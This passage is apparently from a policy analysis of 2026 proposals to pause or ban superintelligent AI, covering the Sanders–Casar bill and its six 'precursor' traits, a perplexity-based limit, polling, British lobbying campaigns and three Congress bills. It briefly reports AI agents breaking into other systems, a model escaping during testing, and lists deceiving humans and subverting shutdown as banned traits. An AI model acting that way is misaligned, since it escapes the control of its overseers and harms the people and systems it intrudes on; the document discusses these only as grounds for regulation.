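Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 AI bill also used the threshold of matching or exceeding human cognition, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

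AI that matches people is AGI, not superintelligence. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary would have permanently banned a product released that same day, which is close to what Ball had predicted.

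The text that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate) sets a higher bar. A system must now beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is still well below "essentially all" tasks. The height of the bar also depends on which humans a court compares the system with, because a model could pass the average adult in most domains long before it passed the best specialists.

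A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part resembles the British definition and is just as hard to test. The September summary had broadened it to include "undermining the U.S. government", which a good propaganda system could arguably do.

The bill combines this permanent ban with a pause on more ordinary systems, those that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Unlike PauseAI's pause, this one could end regardless of what researchers had learned about safety by then.

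The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called the proposal a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. That objection is reasonable against the pause and the "match or exceed" wording, but weaker against a ban that starts well above human level. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, gave them credit but asked for "a more measured approach".

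The bill has not passed either chamber. The Associated Press, writing in Fortune, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

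### Six traits, any one of which is enough

S. 5493 also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
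- probably, subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors named on 3 September among the abilities they wanted to ban

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen argued on 19 November 2026 that this would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. As evidence, he cited the sponsors' press release, which describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI".

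The wording mostly supports him. On research, the sponsors could reply that the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI development, and that a model running experiments for human scientists automates only part of that process. But the bill also covers AI that greatly accelerates the process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. Schlangen admits that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

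The hacking trait more clearly covers an existing model, since Leahy and Alfour already describe Claude Mythos as superhuman at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Deception may be the broadest trait, because read literally it would cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is right about specialised medical systems, which should show none of the six traits. For general models, the bill's provisions are hard to reconcile. The department is supposed to grant charters for advanced AI, yet most advanced models would have at least one trait that made them illegal. The September summary suggests resolving this by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might be able to remove a model's ability to design weapons, but removing its ability to help with AI research would be much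 harder, because a model that writes excellent software will also be useful to people who build AI.

Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The lawyer recommends exactly this, and has the better argument if the harm might be irreversible. Schlangen's objection to the punishment is stronger, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could risk prison over the meaning of "greatly". The lawyer's version of strict liability depends on precise thresholds, which this bill lacks.

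### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the numerical measure, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

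Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Regulators could run the test on a finished model before its release. Unlike a compute threshold, the limit would not loosen as developers learned to train the same model with fewer calculations.

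Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he had serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. No point on the scale marks where superintelligence begins, so lawmakers would also have to pick one.

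### How the definitions rank

The first five definitions in the table are ordered from broadest to narrowest. Perplexity comes last because it doesn't fit on that scale.

| Definition | What it wrongly catches | What it wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one precursor trait (S. 5493) | Leading general models already in use | Very little |
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (September summary) | AGI, including Ball's mathematical system | Specialised systems for hacking or weapons design |
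| Exceeds people in most domains (S. 5493) | Very capable systems that people can control | The same specialised systems, and general ones just below the line |
| Can neutralise human authorities (UK bill) | Almost nothing | Systems whose full ability testers fail to find |
| Leads to human extinction | Nothing | Everything, until it is too late |
| Perplexity below a set level | Good predictors of text that can do little else | Models that became dangerous through reinforcement learning |

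Of the definitions that could work at all, the British one wrongly catches the least. The precursor traits wrongly miss the least, and the British definition ranks fourth on that measure. S. 5493 joins its definitions with "or", so it misses little but catches everything any one of them would catch. Perplexity does badly on both measures.

Someone who thinks that a single missed system could be fatal should prefer the traits, even though they would effectively ban today's leading models unless lawmakers narrow them. The obvious way to narrow them is to replace words such as "greatly" with numbers. For example, a law could forbid AI that speeds up AI research by more than a stated factor, and METR's estimate shows that evaluators can at least begin to measure that speedup.

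## Which demand wins support, and the case for smaller steps

### Polls on a pause and on a ban

Supporters of a pause and of a ban both say the public agrees with them, and they cite similar poll numbers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a national US poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% supported a pause.

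The institute's 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of US adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. So almost half of the 64% wanted a permanent ban, which goes further than the Statement. The rest wanted development to wait for evidence of safety, which PauseAI also asks for. The poll doesn't show whether these people would stop ordinary general models in the meantime, which is what the two campaigns disagree about.

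Tegmark claimed more than the poll supports when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts people who were undecided or wanted only mild rules as opponents of the race.

Comparing the institute's 64% with PauseAI's figures also doesn't show which demand has more support, because the pollsters asked different questions, and wording can move a result by more than the five points between 64% and 69%. In 2023 a survey with fairly neutral wording found 51% support for a pause on AI research, while YouGov's versions of the question found 58% to 61%. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would split one sample at random and ask half about pausing the most powerful AI and half about banning superintelligence, with the same safety condition and the same choice of answers.

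There is slightly better evidence about limited rules, because respondents in two of these surveys also answered a question about regulation. In the institute's poll, 73% supported regulation and 64% supported the halt on superintelligence. In the 2023 survey with the neutral wording, 70% wanted AI regulated roughly as the United States regulates medicines, and 51% supported the pause. Regulation was more popular both times, but it's also the vaguest request, and some respondents may have had a ban in mind.

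People can support something in a poll without caring much about it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres influenced their vote. That suggests the issue now matters to voters, although someone can object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A month later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentioned a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI "slowdown", a word that fits either demand.

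### What British lawmakers signed

ControlAI takes its case directly to lawmakers. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign. More than 30,000 people had also used its online tools to contact their representatives. The group's *2025 Impact report* credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

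Its British campaign had more than 110 supporters by early 2026 and 125 by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

In the statement, the signatories ask the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they don't ask for a ban. They also describe superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and note that scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A lawmaker who wanted licensing and opposed any prohibition could sign all of that, so the 125 signatures show agreement about the danger and support for an incremental demand. Some supporters have since gone further by introducing ControlAI's bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign for a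 prohibition, which should be a better test of whether lawmakers will back one.

A March 2026 amendment to a government cybersecurity bill also stops short of a ban. It would give a minister last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

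These details come from an analysis by lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this conflict of interest and gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their draft.

Their figures support part of the conclusion. In Westminster alone, ControlAI recruited about 70 lawmakers a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in its first year, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law averaged about 118 a year. ControlAI was slower than the last two, but it had only about three people working on Parliament, while the Big Ask had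 10 to 20. It also started without contacts, on a subject most lawmakers had never considered.

lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment for a lawmaker. That seems generous, since signatories only ask the government to keep a promise it has already made. The Big Ask asked MPs for something easier, a signature on a parliamentary motion, but it ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI has yet to get a law passed, and it has little access to the ministers who could help. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, and ControlAI had about one.

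PauseAI's record is harder to compare because the group concentrates on protests and volunteers. Its best-known result with lawmakers is probably an open letter that its British branch released in August 2025, in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments on safety testing. The letter didn't ask for a pause, so both groups have won their clearest support from British lawmakers with requests smaller than their main demand.

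### Whether asking for a pause backfires

Mowshowitz believes the 2023 pause letter backfired, but he doesn't conclude that campaigners should keep quiet. He welcomes Ball's warning against turning AI safety into a partisan fight, but rejects the idea that people should work only on small improvements because powerful opponents might retaliate.

Some people who would like a pause still advise against asking for one. They point to English campaigns against housebuilding, such as the Campaign to Protect Rural England, which talks about protecting the countryside rather than ending construction. The planning system it helped to shape still prevents many houses from being built. AI campaigners could likewise ask for audits and risk reports so demanding that a dangerous model would fail them. This might win more votes, but lawmakers would trust campaigners less if they discovered that an audit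 rule was designed to stop development altogether. Campaigners have also often won by opposing a technology openly, as they did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* makes the most detailed political case against a pause. He wrote it in 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. He argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophe should oppose a pause, because of the version politicians would actually pass.

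A pause would need votes from people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These groups are larger than the AI safety movement, so they would decide its details. They would also want a victory before the next election, and a national moratorium is much quicker to pass than a treaty. Leicht therefore expects the United States to stop first and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence. He thinks a partial pause like this would be worse than none, even though partial success is progress in most areas of policy.

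If only one country banned superintelligence, companies there could keep building and selling ordinary AI, so they would have less reason to leave than under a pause. This advantage disappears if the ban also covers precursors to superintelligence that today's models already have, as the Sanders–Casar bill does.

Campaigners usually reply that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion demanded net-zero carbon emissions by 2025, and Parliament soon adopted a target of 2050. Leicht answers that the effect needs moderates who share the radicals' goal, and he couldn't find any. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre bill within hours, and critics called it "idiocy" and "China First".

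His answer looks weaker now that members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on advanced AI. One sponsor, Don Beyer, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. But it would be hard to show that campaigners caused the change. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral, Amodei called for a slowdown, and companies disclosed further break-ins by their AI agents. Beyer cited the incidents and experts' warnings as reasons to act.

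### A pause that waits for a test

A conditional pause begins only when tests show that a model has reached a set danger level. In 2023, some safety researchers preferred this to the pause letter's proposal, which set the limit at GPT-4. In one example, a developer would have to stop once its model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself without help. The developer could continue after showing that the danger would not arise.

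Supporters of a conditional pause argued that waiting would give researchers stronger models to study during the pause. It would also give governments clearer evidence of danger, making them more willing to stop, perhaps for longer. Companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing, and more people would accept a rule against building dangerous systems than a rule against building anything stronger than GPT-4. But a conditional pause is harder to explain and easier to game, and it fails if the tests miss the danger. Supporters thought regulators could deal with this last problem by setting the trigger low.

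The events of 2026 partly support them, because evidence of danger did make companies more willing to stop. Lau and colleagues report that after that summer's incidents, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. But the alarm came after AI agents had already broken into other systems, and a conditional pause should begin earlier than that. The pledges were also voluntary, so no law set when training had to stop or the conditions for resuming it.

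### Three bills before Congress

The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, but on 16 September 2026 it joined a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind both the pause letter and the Statement, signed too, so it also asks for smaller steps.

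By early December there were three bills of this kind. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What it would require | Could it halt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if the government finds the model dangerous |
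| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations, and approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican) | Government standards, and tests by government evaluators inside companies before internal or public use | Yes, by blocking release or through an emergency order |

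The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. That version falls short of the minimum the September letter asked for because it lacks binding standards.

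The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would put into law the Trump administration's informal practice of approving models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A statute would at least make the rules public. But approval before release does little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026.

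The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

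That makes the SAFE AI Act hard to classify. The bill leaves it to officials to decide whether to pause AI. They could use these powers to the full and impose something close to PauseAI's halt or ControlAI's rule against AI improving AI, or they could choose not to use them and let development continue.

### Whether smaller steps come in time

Campaigners for a ban answer that rules of this kind don't stop the race, because a company can publish its safety plans, pass its audits and report its accidents while it trains a stronger model. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Mowshowitz supports incremental work but doesn't expect it to be enough on its own. Miotti argues that countries will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if they understand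 the danger, which is a reason to talk about extinction even when asking for less than a ban.

This answer is strong against disclosure rules such as California's but weaker against the SAFE AI Act, which could slow the race directly. The Act's main problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, developers will need only about one-fifteenth as much by then.

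Leicht wants governments to start with transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, then build up independent auditing, and finally write narrow rules for whatever problems the auditors find. He thinks this could take months to years. His plan makes sense if there is time to learn from each stage, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could reasonably doubt that the rules will be in place before it arrives.

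Companies can also weaken small steps before they become law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He also feared that passing it would forestall stronger rules. Hashim edits Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, but the risk he describes applies to any compromise that lets Congress consider the matter closed.

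Even the incremental bills face difficult votes. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, but signed a voluntary safety accord with company leaders later that month. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.
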